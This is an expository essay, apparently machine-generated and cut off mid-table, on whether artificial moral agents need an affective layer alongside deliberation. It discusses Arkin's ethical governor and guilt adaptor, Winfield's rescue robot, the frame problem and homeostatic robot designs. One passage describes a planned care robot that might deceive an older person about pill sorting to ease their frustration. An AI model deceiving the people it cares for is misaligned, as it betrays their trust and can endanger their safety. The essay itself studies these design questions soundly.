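# Combining an affective layer with deliberative reasoning in artificial moral agents

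## What an artificial moral agent is, and what an affective layer would add

An artificial moral agent is a machine, either a robot or a piece of software, that takes moral considerations into account in its choices. The term leaves open whether the machine could be held responsible for what it does. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, traces the phrase to a 2000 paper by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, who used it for future systems that would be sensitive to moral considerations while carrying out their tasks. The field that tries to build these agents is usually called machine ethics.

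Some of the earliest work on artificial moral agents concerned reasoning. Allen recalls, in the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, that he began by asking whether a computer could work out the verdicts of ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's. That question is about deliberation, which means representing several possible actions, comparing them by consequences, rules or reasons, and choosing before acting. Other researchers suspect that a moral machine also needs something like emotion. They would add an affective layer, a part that quickly marks situations or options as good, bad or dangerous and so changes what the agent attends to, learns or does. Researchers disagree about whether a machine needs both processes and, if so, how to connect them.

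### A robot in the kitchen

Suppose a home-care robot works in the house of an elderly woman. It cooks, carries things, reminds her to take her medicine, and talks with her and her relatives. One day it is crossing the kitchen with a pan of boiling water when a visiting child runs into its path. On another day the woman misses a dose of her medicine and asks the robot to hide this from her daughter.

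The missed dose is plainly a moral matter. *Consciousness and Ethics* (Wallach, Allen and Franklin, 2011) counts any choice as moral if consideration for its effects on others influences it. That definition also covers stopping for the child, though this may look more like ordinary safety engineering. Both incidents also fit the working definition in Wallach and Allen's book, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Machines*, that moral agents regulate their behaviour in light of the harms they may cause "or the duties they may neglect". The kitchen incident mostly concerns a harm, while the missed dose mostly concerns conflicting duties.

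### Moor's levels of ethical agent

Researchers often sort such machines by a scheme from the philosopher James Moor, which Czyszczoń (2025) tests against the European Union's AI Act. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions have good or bad consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. One example is a cockpit device that warns the pilot when the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can do this too, and they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something).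 Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

Moor recommends that researchers aim for explicit agents. He thinks implicit agents are too easy to design and full agents might never exist.

A home robot with a proximity sensor that cuts power to its wheels would be an implicit ethical agent. The sensor might be most of what the robot needs in the kitchen, but it would be useless when the client asks the robot to keep the missed dose secret. The robot would then have to find out what is at stake for the two women and settle a conflict between them, which would make it an explicit ethical agent or something close to one.

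The affective and deliberative parts of a machine correspond only loosely to the implicit and explicit agents that Moor (2007) describes in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*. Moor calls the safety mechanisms of implicit agents "designed reflexes", a term that would suit an affective alarm well. But his implicit agents produce automatic actions for fixed situations, whereas an affective layer may learn from experience and may redirect attention without triggering any set response. An explicit agent need not step through written principles, since Moor allows that it might acquire its ethical insight by training a neural network. He also grants that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be one of degree, and that a single agent can be of more than one type. A robot with a fast alarm and a slow reasoner would probably be both implicit and explicit.

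In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 systems, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) object that Moor never defines a moral agent, which leaves it debatable whether an autopilot is an agent at all. They also present a stricter definition by the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who holds that a moral agent makes free choices, deliberates about what it ought to do, and understands and applies moral rules correctly in the standard cases. Himma also requires it to be conscious, which no present system seems to be.

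Himma's definition may be right about people, but it makes deliberation part of moral agency, so it would rule out by definition a moral agent that runs on affect alone. The weaker definition leaves open whether such an agent is possible. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) take this approach in *Why Machine Ethics?*, postponing the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and asking how to get it to act as if it were a moral agent. They also do so for a practical reason, because the harm an autonomous system causes in ignorance matters to the people it hurts, even though the system may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire.

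### Rules, learning and two meanings of "hybrid"

Moor's levels describe what a machine can do but give little information about where its values come from. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) provides the usual terms for that, dividing designs into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid.

In a top-down design, the system evaluates actions using an ethical theory or a set of rules. These commitments are explicit, so the system can cite them to explain what it did. But Allen points out that it is hard to write rules specific enough to apply unambiguously everywhere, and that some rules require more information than any machine could gather and process, a problem he calls a "computational black hole". For example, a utilitarian robot that tried to trace every consequence of carrying a pan across a kitchen would never finish calculating, so it would never move the pan.

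A bottom-up design starts without a moral theory. The agent tries out actions and receives rewards for good ones, or a population of agents evolves under selection for good behaviour. Such systems can generalise to new situations from limited information, but once they become complex, it is often unclear why they produced a particular result. Wallach adds that learning and evolution are slow even on computers, and that nobody has said precisely what goal a moral agent should evolve towards.

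Hybrid approaches combine written principles with learning. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, describe a continuum of methods with the popular techniques at its two ends. Hard-coded rules are at one end, and learning from human feedback is at the other. In learning from human feedback, people's judgements of a language model's answers guide its training, and nobody states a moral principle directly. The three researchers argue for more work in the middle, where a system might be adaptable and still open to inspection and control.

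"Hybrid" in the sense of rules plus learning describes where a machine's values come from, whereas joining an affective layer to deliberation determines which processes run when the machine has to act. A design can have either feature without the other. An engineer could hand-code an alarm that stops a robot when a child comes close and a planner that applies written duties to everything else. That robot would have affect and deliberation but would learn nothing. Conversely, Marcello Guarini built a small neural network that learned to classify short case descriptions ("Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved") as acceptable or unacceptable. His results were mixed, and Wallach takes them to suggest that such a network would need top-down principles to be accurate and to offer reasons. A version that included those principles and ran as one slow procedure would combine rules with learning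 but have no fast affective layer.

Part of the confusion comes from designs that are hybrid in both senses, combining rules with learning and affect with deliberation. In the proposal that Allen describes, bottom-up learning forms "a kind of reactive layer" that gives sound first responses, and top-down principles later review the outcomes and retrain it. The learned part of this design is also the fast part, but learning and speed don't have to go together. A language model that reasons at length learned to do so in training, and a reflex can be a few hand-written lines of code. Calling affect plus deliberation a "two-layer" design and keeping "hybrid" for rules plus learning avoids the confusion.

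### Affect as a control signal

Authors also use the word "affect" in different ways. Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz complain in *The architectural basis of affective states and processes* that many writers confuse emotion with the broader concept of affect, which also includes moods, attitudes, desires and preferences. The useful sense for designing machines is functional. An affective signal marks something as good or bad to some degree, called its valence, and the rest of the system changes its behaviour in response.

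In the kitchen, the robot's cameras might pick up a small body moving fast towards it. The affective layer assigns the scene a strongly negative value, perhaps a single number. This value makes the robot suspend whatever it was planning, point its cameras at the child and slow its wheels. Afterwards the robot stores a trace of the near miss, so that the doorway where it happened has a mildly negative value the next time the robot approaches it with something hot. The affective layer has changed the robot's attention, action and learning before the robot has compared options or consulted a rule.

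Psychologists describe simple biological affect in similar terms. Ortony, Norman and Revelle distinguish reactive, routine and reflective levels of processing. The reactive level has only "proto-affect", which controls approach and avoidance and can interrupt the levels above it. Cochrane (2018) bases his theory of emotion on negative feedback, the principle a thermostat uses to correct a room's temperature. He treats emotions, moods and even long-term commitments as increasingly sophisticated layers of regulation. With a view this broad, it is unclear whether the simplest mechanisms count as affect. A bumper switch that stops a robot's wheels on contact marks contact as bad, in a sense, but it influences nothing else the robot does, and it seems to matter little whether we call it affect.

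Affect in this sense is different from recognising a user's emotions. A robot that detects distress in its client's voice has information about her, which a purely deliberative machine could ignore or use as one more fact. Allen thinks such information is essential to moral sensitivity, because a robot that causes anger or sadness ought to re-evaluate what it did. Wallach expects the need for it to vary with the job, since a financial system could calculate net welfare without reading anyone's mood, while a service robot in the home would need to read moods.

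Displaying emotion is also different from having an affective layer. The home robot could look worried with no valence signal inside it, and a faceless robot could have a very active affective layer. Kismet, a robot head from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, could respond to a sad face by looking sad. Allen sees a danger in such displays, since people may assume the machine has more empathy than it does, and it may be unable to help them.

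The functional definition does not depend on whether a machine could actually experience fear or concern. That question does matter to the objection that robots without empathy will overlook human needs. Moor replies that a robot might learn about emotions without having them, by using a database of human needs and the behaviour that indicates them. Wallach and colleagues concede that agents without empathy, or without the capacity for pleasure and pain, may fail at certain kinds of moral challenge, but they deny that every moral challenge requires these capacities.

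### Signals from the body and signals from experience

Some affective signals come from the agent's own condition, such as a hot motor, a low battery or a damaged arm. An affective layer that uses these signals is a somatic layer. Other signals come from past outcomes. The agent learns that a kind of situation or action tends to turn out well or badly, and stores that estimate. The neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic markers combine the two, because they are bodily signals that people learn from past outcomes and that bias their choices. A designer can also program a signal directly, such as an alarm for when children are near hot liquids.

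The source of an affective layer's signals matters because boiling water that would scald a child may not harm the robot. A layer that monitored only the robot's own temperature, charge and damage would detect nothing wrong until after the collision, and perhaps not even then. To be morally useful, its signals must be connected to the condition of other people, whether by learning, by design or by a less direct route.

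### Why the two incidents seem to need different things

A fast response makes sense in the kitchen because there is very little time, the harm is physical and a camera can detect it in advance, and nobody disputes that scalding a child is bad. Even so, the right response is less obvious than it looks, because a robot that stops suddenly may throw the water forward over the child.

With the missed dose, the robot has time, perhaps until the daughter next calls, to find out whether missing a single dose of this medicine is dangerous, whether this has happened before, and whether the client agreed that her daughter should see her records. Not volunteering the fact is also different from lying when the daughter asks. A fast signal might mark both deception and the client's distress as bad, which would not help the robot choose between them. Designers can foresee some of this. Yale Scientific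 uses a very similar case, a robot caregiver whose patient refuses medication, to illustrate behaviour that designers can program directly as long as the robot's autonomy and sensitivity are limited. A programmed rule such as "Always report a missed dose" would treat a forgotten vitamin and a forgotten heart drug alike, and ignore what the client had agreed to.

The roles of deliberation and affect overlap. Deliberation could help in the kitchen if it happened earlier, when the robot might have decided not to carry boiling water while a child was in the house. Affect could help with the missed dose by flagging a request for secrecy as worth thinking about. Allen makes the related point that an agent can ask some questions before it acts, but often has to return to them afterwards and adjust its reactions for next time.

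### Four views

The disagreement is older than computers. As Allen and colleagues note, the Stoics regarded emotion as irrelevant and dangerous to ethical judgement, while more recent work on emotional intelligence suggests that rational behaviour depends on it. Applied to machines, it has produced four main positions:

- Deliberation is enough, because a machine that represents harms and duties correctly and reasons well about them has no need of an emotion-like signal, which would mostly import human errors.
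- Affect is the foundation, because reasoning has nothing to aim at unless some outcomes already count as good or bad for the agent.
- A moral machine needs two layers, a fast alarm that can interrupt or act at once and a slower process that reasons.
- One learned system can do both jobs, because training may produce quick evaluation and extended reasoning in the same network without anyone building separate parts.

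Much of the choice between them depends on facts. Supporters of affect rely heavily on evidence about people, including dual-process theories that divide human judgement into fast and slow kinds, and it is uncertain how much of that evidence applies to a machine built differently. The argument from speed depends on how long deliberation takes. If the robot can finish reasoning before the child reaches the pan, the kitchen incident no longer favours a separate alarm. The choice also depends on how much a fast signal can represent. A single number can represent that something is bad, but perhaps not for whom, or whether a promise makes a difference. A design with both processes needs an arbitration rule to determine which one controls the wheels when the alarm signals a full stop but the planner has calculated that stopping will spill the water.

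## The case for deliberation without affect

People who think deliberation is enough often start by arguing that its mistakes are easier to trace and fix. Suppose the home-care robot tells the daughter about the missed dose when it should have kept quiet. If it followed an explicit rule, an engineer can find the rule, see which fact triggered it and rewrite it. The engineer can also check in advance what the robot will do under each combination of the facts the rule mentions. If the robot spoke up because experience had attached a negative value to requests for secrecy, the engineer can change that value but can't tell from it which earlier cases produced it or whether they resembled this one.

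Proponents of deliberation without affect also argue that emotions cause harm, usually citing war. Frightened people shoot at civilians they mistake for attackers, and angry people take revenge, so they argue that a machine without fear or anger would avoid some of the worst things people do. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* describes a survey in which a US military mental health team asked soldiers and Marines about battlefield ethics. The results suggested room for improvement, and the team recommended ethics training. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that autonomous robots would eventually be able to behave more ethically in combat than human soldiers. The survey gives his claim limited support, because the team had no earlier survey to compare its results with, and evidence that people behave badly doesn't show that a robot would behave better.

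Emotions also restrain people from doing harm, and critics often cite psychopathy as a sign of what happens without them. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, concede that their design for a military robot has no compassion, which some people may consider a serious deficit. They reply that the laws of war already contain a good deal of compassion, so a robot that strictly obeys them does show compassion for civilians and the wounded. This may be the best argument for deliberation without affect, because it explains how a machine could act well without the feelings that led people to write good rules. The argument is weaker in situations the drafters of those rules did not foresee.

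### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's group built a prototype of such a robot in a simulator. Its main moral component is an ethical governor, which they named after the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits. The governor sits between the robot's controller, which proposes actions, and the weapons that carry them out. When the controller proposes to fire, the governor goes through these steps:

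1. An evidence generator turns sensor readings, mission data and the proposed action into logical statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It does this again on every cycle.
2. A constraint interpreter fetches the constraints that apply to the mission. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations come from the rules of engagement alone.
3. The interpreter checks the prohibitions. If firing would violate even one, the governor blocks it.
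4. If firing violates no prohibition, the interpreter looks for an obligation to fire. If it finds none, the governor blocks the action anyway.
5. If there is an obligation, another component searches the available weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage. If none is proportionate, the robot holds its fire.

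In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers inside a zone where it may attack, but they are attending a funeral at a cemetery. The controller attacks any identified enemy by default, so it proposes to fire. The governor prohibits attacks when the aircraft has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The cemetery counts as a landmark, so the governor blocks the attack and sends the reason to the planning system, which can inform the human commander. Anyone who disagreed with the outcome would know exactly which constraint to dispute.

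The governor's logic is simple. Arkin said in an interview on Robohub that it does not have to be deep, because the rules are often so explicit. Getting the evidence the governor needs is harder. Arkin and colleagues assume that the robot can accurately tell legitimate targets from other people, but they admit that current technology cannot do this in most situations. The military may never have used the design. When Hyman, a technology writer, asked whether the US defence department intended to use it, Arkin replied that "you never really know". He also said in the Robohub interview that his group had developed a version of the governor for health care.

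The governor also needs a safe default. Arkin and colleagues treat doing nothing as ethically permissible, which is mostly plausible when the alternative is firing a missile. The home robot has no such default when it is carrying boiling water, since even stopping is risky. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension. A governor for this robot would need to compare several imperfect actions instead of just vetoing one.

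### Why the group added guilt

The governor relies on forecasts, and a strike it approved may kill people the forecasts missed. The group's design therefore includes a second component, the ethical adaptor, which Arkin and Patrick Ulam described in 2009. An abstract of Arkin's original proposal, reproduced in FoAM's *robot ethics*, already recommends affective functions "as an adaptive component in the event of unethical action".

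The adaptor represents guilt as a single number. The group chose guilt because it concerns a particular act, whereas shame concerns the whole agent, and because psychologists associate guilt with constructive change. The group says that the robot feels nothing.

Two kinds of event raise the number. A human operator may criticise what the robot did, or the robot may find that it caused more damage than it had predicted. After each strike, the robot estimates the damage from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground, and compares this with the governor's forecast. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the adaptor calculates an amount of guilt:

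guilt = *a* × (β − θ)

In this formula, β is how guilt-inducing the event was and θ is a threshold that the robot has from the start of the mission. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the mission gets more important. To find β, the adaptor multiplies four quantities by their weights and adds them up, along with a term that depends on input from the operator. In the group's demonstration, the weights were:

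| What the robot counts | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | infinite |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target's importance allowed | 25 |

In the demonstration, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties or excessive damage. Two noncombatants die and a nearby building is badly damaged. The designers count each of the two underestimates as one unit, so β is 2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25 = 77. They omit θ and the operator's term. The mission has medium importance, which makes *a* 0.75 and the guilt 57.75.

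The adaptor responds by switching off weapons. Each class of weapon has its own guilt limit, which is lowest for the most destructive classes. With guilt at 57.75, the helicopter loses its bombs, so it attacks the next target with missiles. More noncombatants die, guilt reaches its maximum of 100, and the adaptor switches off every weapon until an operator overrides the system or people review the mission afterwards. The helicopter can still do reconnaissance.

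Arkin and colleagues stress that these numbers are arbitrary placeholders. Even so, it is odd that the two deaths contribute only 2 of the 77 points and the bad forecasts contribute the other 75. The total seems to reflect failed prediction more than harm. On a highly important mission, *a* would be 0.5, so the same strike would produce only 38.5 points of guilt.

The robot's guilt also builds up slowly. The robot assesses the damage only after the weapon has landed, and the total can only rise during the mission unless an operator steps in. Guilt changes the robot's behaviour only when it crosses a limit, and it never protects the people in the strike that raised it. The equivalent in the kitchen would be a robot that may no longer carry hot liquids because it has already scalded someone, whereas an alarm would have to respond while the child was still running.

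In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs describes the guilt variable as a counter and a less demanding alternative to a full self-diagnosis. The robot becomes more cautious when something goes wrong, even if it has not identified the cause. Briggs suggests we might also think of the number as the robot's trust in its own ethical competence. If he is right, supporters of deliberation can accept the adaptor, since a counter with fixed limits is an explicit rule that anyone can read.

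The adaptor does reveal a weakness in the governor, which cannot detect that its own forecasts are poor, but the adaptor doesn't fix that weakness. The group had planned, but not implemented, a review stage that could turn the causes of guilt into new prohibitions. Without that stage, the helicopter would use smaller weapons but keep making the same bad forecasts.

### Letting emotion choose between theories

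A later project from Arkin's laboratory gave emotion a larger role. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, planned a robot that would draw on utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and W. D. Ross's theory of duty, in which any duty can give way to a more important one. When these led to different actions, an arbiter would pick one, and a "moral emotional state" would bias its choice. The researchers wanted to test the robot in two situations. In one, it plays a game with a child and might lose on purpose. In the other, it helps an older person practise sorting pills and might deceive them to reduce their frustration, at some risk to safety.

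When it had to act, the robot would look for similar cases in a stored set rather than work out on the spot what Kant would recommend. To build the set, the researchers planned to describe situations to 100 to 200 members of the public and ask what they would do, and to ask ethics experts what each theory recommends. The robot would calculate empathy with the same formula that the adaptor used for guilt.

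The 2019 paper describes a plan and has no results. It is also unclear whose emotions would bias the arbiter, since the researchers sometimes mean the robot's simulated state and sometimes the state of the people it is dealing with. If they mean the client's frustration, a purely deliberative machine could take that into account too. If they mean the robot's own state, the home robot might tell the daughter the truth on Monday and conceal it on Tuesday because its guilt variable had changed, which is not a reason to lie under any of the three theories.

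### An agent that learns reasons

A more recent design leaves emotion out and tries to improve the reasoning. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers can make such an agent behave morally by rewarding good outcomes, but Dargasz objects that this tends to tie them to one ethical theory, that only consequences matter. Her agent has a separate module that reasons about the agent's duties.

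The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It might knock people off the bridge if it collides with them, and people sometimes fall into the water, where they will drown unless the agent rescues them. The module uses default rules, which hold unless a more important rule overrides them. One rule creates a duty to rescue anyone in the water, and another creates a duty not to push anyone off the bridge. If the agent cannot fulfill both duties, a priority order determines which takes precedence.

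The module then passes each duty to a part of the system that suits it. A neural network can learn to carry out rescues. For the duty not to push, Dargasz suggests shielding, which blocks any action that would break a constraint, much as Arkin's governor does.

The agent learns its rules from a "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system. Suppose the agent ignores someone who is drowning because it has no rule about people in water. The judge tells the agent that it had a reason to rescue the person, and the agent adds the rule. It can learn priorities the same way. This is a clear advantage over the guilt variable, which rises when something goes wrong but doesn't indicate which reason the robot overlooked.

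People can also criticize the rules. Dargasz thinks an agent that ranks rescue above not pushing, and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another, is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people would strongly disagree, and because the ranking is explicit, they can find it and ask for it to be reversed.

Dargasz reports that the prototype learned such rules and acted on them in initial tests. The judge was a rule-based program, so the results mainly show that an agent can learn rules that someone has already formulated. Dargasz also discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities. The framework seems to treat a duty to rescue the same whether the attempt is almost sure to succeed or almost hopeless.

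### The robot that dithered

Alan Winfield and his colleagues built a robot that predicts consequences, and they regard it as a consequentialist machine. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* gives a practical reason for this approach: a simulation can estimate consequences, but it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave one of their small e-puck robots a "consequence engine", an internal simulator that predicts how each of the robot's possible next actions would affect it and others. According to an account on Robohub, the engine runs twice a second and can simulate about 30 actions each time. The engine rules out the bad actions, and the robot's ordinary controller chooses among the rest.

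The researchers marked out a virtual hole and gave the robot a destination beyond it. A second robot, which could not detect the hole, played the part of a human. The first robot followed a short rule. If all of its actions would leave the human equally safe, it did whatever was safe for itself. Otherwise, it took the action least dangerous to the human, even at some risk to itself.

Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) describes three trials from the experiment, each with several runs. In the first, the robot was alone and steered around the hole. In the second, another robot playing the "human" headed straight for the hole, and the first robot left its route to intercept it. In every run, the "human" swerved to avoid a collision and so missed the hole.

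In the third trial, two "humans" headed for the hole and the robot detected them at about the same moment. It saved one in 16 of 33 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 runs, or 42%, it saved neither, although Winfield says there was clearly time to save one. In the videos, the robot sometimes started towards one, detected the other almost immediately, changed direction, and lost the time it needed.

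I don't think the experiment supports the conclusion that the robot needed emotion to decide. The engine produced its predictions on time, so slow reasoning didn't cause the robot's failure. It probably failed because it decided afresh on every cycle, with nothing to favour the rescue it had already begun. When two people are in nearly equal danger, a slight change in anyone's position can reverse the decision.

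An affective layer could easily have the same fault. Two equally strong danger signals would pull the robot back and forth just as two equally good predictions did, and an alarm that responded to whichever person the robot had noticed last might be worse. Affect would help only if the signal persisted and kept the robot's attention on the first person in danger. But the benefit would then come from the persistence, which a programmer can add directly with a commitment rule that makes the robot continue its current rescue until the person is safe or beyond help, and then look again. That rule would still let the robot save both people when it had time.

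Winfield deliberately left such a rule out because he thought ethicists should decide whom a robot rescues, and because he wanted to test an evenly balanced dilemma. A reader of the post pointed out that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots solved such dilemmas by choosing at random and then sticking to the choice. Winfield reports no runs with a rule like this, so we can't be sure how many of the 14 failures it would have prevented. Evidence from physical robots was scarce. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had equipped robots with moral principles, including this one.

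### The frame problem

Winfield's robot had to consider only a hole, one or two others to protect and a few dozen possible moves. A house contains far more things that could matter. The frame problem, in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's broad sense, is the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action are relevant without checking all of them.

Briggs retells Dennett's story of three robots. The first fails because it misses an obvious implication of its action. The second can infer consequences, but it fails because it is still busy inferring irrelevant ones. The third can recognise irrelevant consequences, but it spends its time listing all the ones it has decided to ignore. Allen has a similar worry about a "computational black hole".

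Briggs shows how hard it can be for a robot to follow even a trivial moral rule. He imagines a robot in a room with towers of soda cans, which must not knock down any tower that doesn't belong to its operator. It refuses an order to knock down someone else's red tower. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives through the cans because it has no rule that connects driving forward with knocking things over. The programmer can add that rule, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. If the programmer somehow covered every such case, the robot might have to make so many inferences that it would stop functioning. For this reason, Briggs thinks simulated affect can be very useful when a robot must decide too quickly for full planning.

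He also describes an operator who lies to the robot, saying that the red tower is really green or that its owner has given it away. A robot that believes everything is easy to fool, but one that stops believing its operator after a single forbidden order soon becomes useless to honest people who made a mistake. The home robot would face this problem if its client claimed that her daughter had agreed not to hear about missed doses.

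These examples combine two difficulties. The first is that the robot may not recognise that an action is harmful, and affect has no obvious advantage here. An affective alarm meant to go off before the tower falls also has to connect driving forward with falling cans, and a bad feeling about red towers would not reveal whether the operator was lying. The second difficulty is computational load, where a fast signal looks most useful.

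### Compiling rules in advance

Supporters of deliberation can reply that the reasoning doesn't all have to happen at the last moment. Engineers and ethicists can spend months thinking through a type of situation, then compile their conclusions into a check that takes almost no time to run. Arkin's prohibition on attacking near cultural landmarks, for example, rests on international law and long arguments about what soldiers may destroy, but the governor only has to test whether two statements are true.

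The same could work in the kitchen. Before the robot goes on sale, its designers could simulate thousands of encounters between a child and a robot carrying a hot pan, varying the speed, the distance and the amount of water to find out when it is better to slow down, turn away or stop. The robot would store the results in a table and look up the answer. It would not need to consider the colour of the walls or the price of the pan, because the designers would already have excluded them. How much time it has depends on reaction times and stopping distances, but the table lookup is unlikely to be the slow part.

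This reply is limited because the table covers only situations that someone foresaw. A robot whose camera mistakes the child for a dog will also look up the wrong entry. Compiled rules work poorly for the missed dose too, since its details are hard to list in advance, but in that case the robot has time to deliberate.

A critic could also object that a compiled check is just an affective alarm. The objection has some merit, because the robot isn't deliberating when it looks up an answer without comparing options. If the check also marked the scene as bad and redirected the robot's attention, it would meet the functional definition of an affective layer. A supporter of deliberation may have to accept a machine with a fast part and a slow part.

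They need not accept that the fast part has to resemble emotion or get its values from experience. The designers can trace each entry in the table back to the simulations and reasons that produced it, which they usually cannot do with a cached value (a stored estimate that the agent learned from past outcomes). Where people can foresee the danger and the robot can detect it, a compiled rule can be as fast as an affective signal and easier to correct.

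## The case for building morality on affect

Compiled rules can make the home-care robot stop for a child only because its designers had already decided that scalding a child is worse than spilling water on the floor. Their simulations showed how to prevent the scald but could not show that a scald is bad. People who want to build morality on affect start from this point. Philosophers call the general view sentimentalism. Its best-known defender, David Hume, held in the eighteenth century that reason serves the passions and cannot set goals by itself.

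Applied to machines, the argument has four steps:

1. Reasoning finds the means to an agent's ends and checks whether those ends are consistent. It does not supply the ends.
2. Ends come from caring, which means that some outcomes count as good or bad for the agent in a way that moves it to act.
3. Moral ends are a kind of caring about how things go for others.
4. A machine without anything like caring therefore has no moral ends of its own, and at best it carries out somebody else's.

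IAI's *A puzzle about emotional robots* gives an example of reasoning that seems to involve no emotion. If a loaf costs £1 in one shop and £2 in another, someone who wants bread should buy it from the first, other things being equal. A sentimentalist can agree and add that the prices matter only because the shopper wants bread.

Followers of Kant reject the first step because they think reason alone can show that we must treat people in certain ways. Many engineers would accept the first step but object to the last, since they can write the machine's goals themselves.

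### The comparison with psychopaths

Mark Coeckelbergh examines a version of the argument in *Moral appearances* (2010). If morality depends on emotions, current robots cannot be moral, because they lack consciousness, mental states and feelings. It is also unclear how anyone could show that a robot had them. Engineers could at most program robots to follow rules, and Coeckelbergh says such "psychopathic" robots would seem dangerous because they would lack full moral agency.

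The comparison between psychopaths and affectless robots draws on clinical findings about people who know moral rules but feel little for others, and it fits robots imperfectly. A psychopath is dangerous partly because he wants money, status or revenge and has little to hold him back. A robot with no affect would not want these things. But Crable points out in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that human sociopaths at least fear the consequences for themselves. The robot would lack that fear too, and would probably do most of its harm by carrying out badly specified goals.

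Coeckelbergh thinks engineers might one day build "quasi-moral" robots that learn to appear emotional and fully moral, and he does not conclude that robots need real emotions. He finds such robots less troubling than they first seem, because human morality relies on such appearances too.

That conclusion gives sentimentalists less than they want, because if appearing to have emotions is enough, the robot needs no affective layer. But a convincing face would not make the robot stop the pan when the child runs in. For a similar reason, Damasio wants an empathic AI to do more than act out emotions. He tells Crable that it must plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others were happening to itself.

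### Machines with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. Living things have a basic goal of their own, which is homeostasis, or keeping their bodies in a condition compatible with life. Man and Damasio think feelings are how an organism with a mind registers the state of its body. A machine that regulated itself in a similar way might acquire a source of motivation and a way to evaluate its own behaviour.

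Most robots have little to regulate, because people keep them charged and repaired. Man and Damasio would therefore build robots from soft materials full of sensors. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes a robot that could detect a cut in its skin and start a repair. A neural network would learn how events outside the robot affect its condition, so the robot might avoid a sharp edge before touching it. Man and Damasio expect such a robot to discover its basic goals instead of receiving them from a designer.

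A robot that protects its own body has goals, but not yet moral ones. To address this, Man and Damasio propose two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". According to Science News, they argue that a robot already capable of genuine feeling would behave ethically if its own feelings were necessarily linked to those of others. Nearly all the morality comes from the second rule, which does not follow from the first.

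In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, start from the fact that an agent with a body is part of the world it acts in. The world can therefore damage its sensors, its limbs and even the process that selects its actions. Some of this damage is irreversible. It is easy to put the lid back on a glass jar, but very hard to restore a shattered one. An agent can also reach a state in which nothing it does makes any difference, which amounts to death.

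To avoid such states for a long time in an unpredictable world, the agent should keep its options open. The researchers call this empowerment, which is roughly the agent's influence over the variety of states it could reach later. Other agents can expand those options by cooperating or reduce them by competing, so an agent that plans far enough ahead has a reason to keep its partners able to act. The researchers suggest that over time it may begin to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

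The argument is weakest when applied to other people. It gives an agent a reason to protect partners who are useful or predictable, but the home robot has to protect a toddler who is neither. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a simulation in which an agent with no explicit goal of helping gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move around more. This happened when the agent's representation included the pet's states, so the pet's movements may simply have counted towards the variety that the agent was maximising.

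### Observing hunger and sharing it

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether simulated agents that regulate themselves will help each other. They based their first environment on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has access to food, while the other, the Partner, cannot act.

Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 0.1 probability of dropping to low, where it stays until the agent gets food. At each step the Possessor either eats the food or passes it to the Partner. The simulation ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

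The Possessor learns by trial and error. Its reward depends on its drive, *D*, which measures how far its energy is from where it should be:

reward = β × (*D* before − *D* after)

Here the constant β scales the reward. If *D* reflects only the Possessor's own energy, eating is always the best choice, because passing the food leaves the Possessor at risk of running low. Yoshida and Man compared this version with three others, including two that coupled the agents by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's.

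| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Shares the Partner's drive | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food selectively when the Partner was low |

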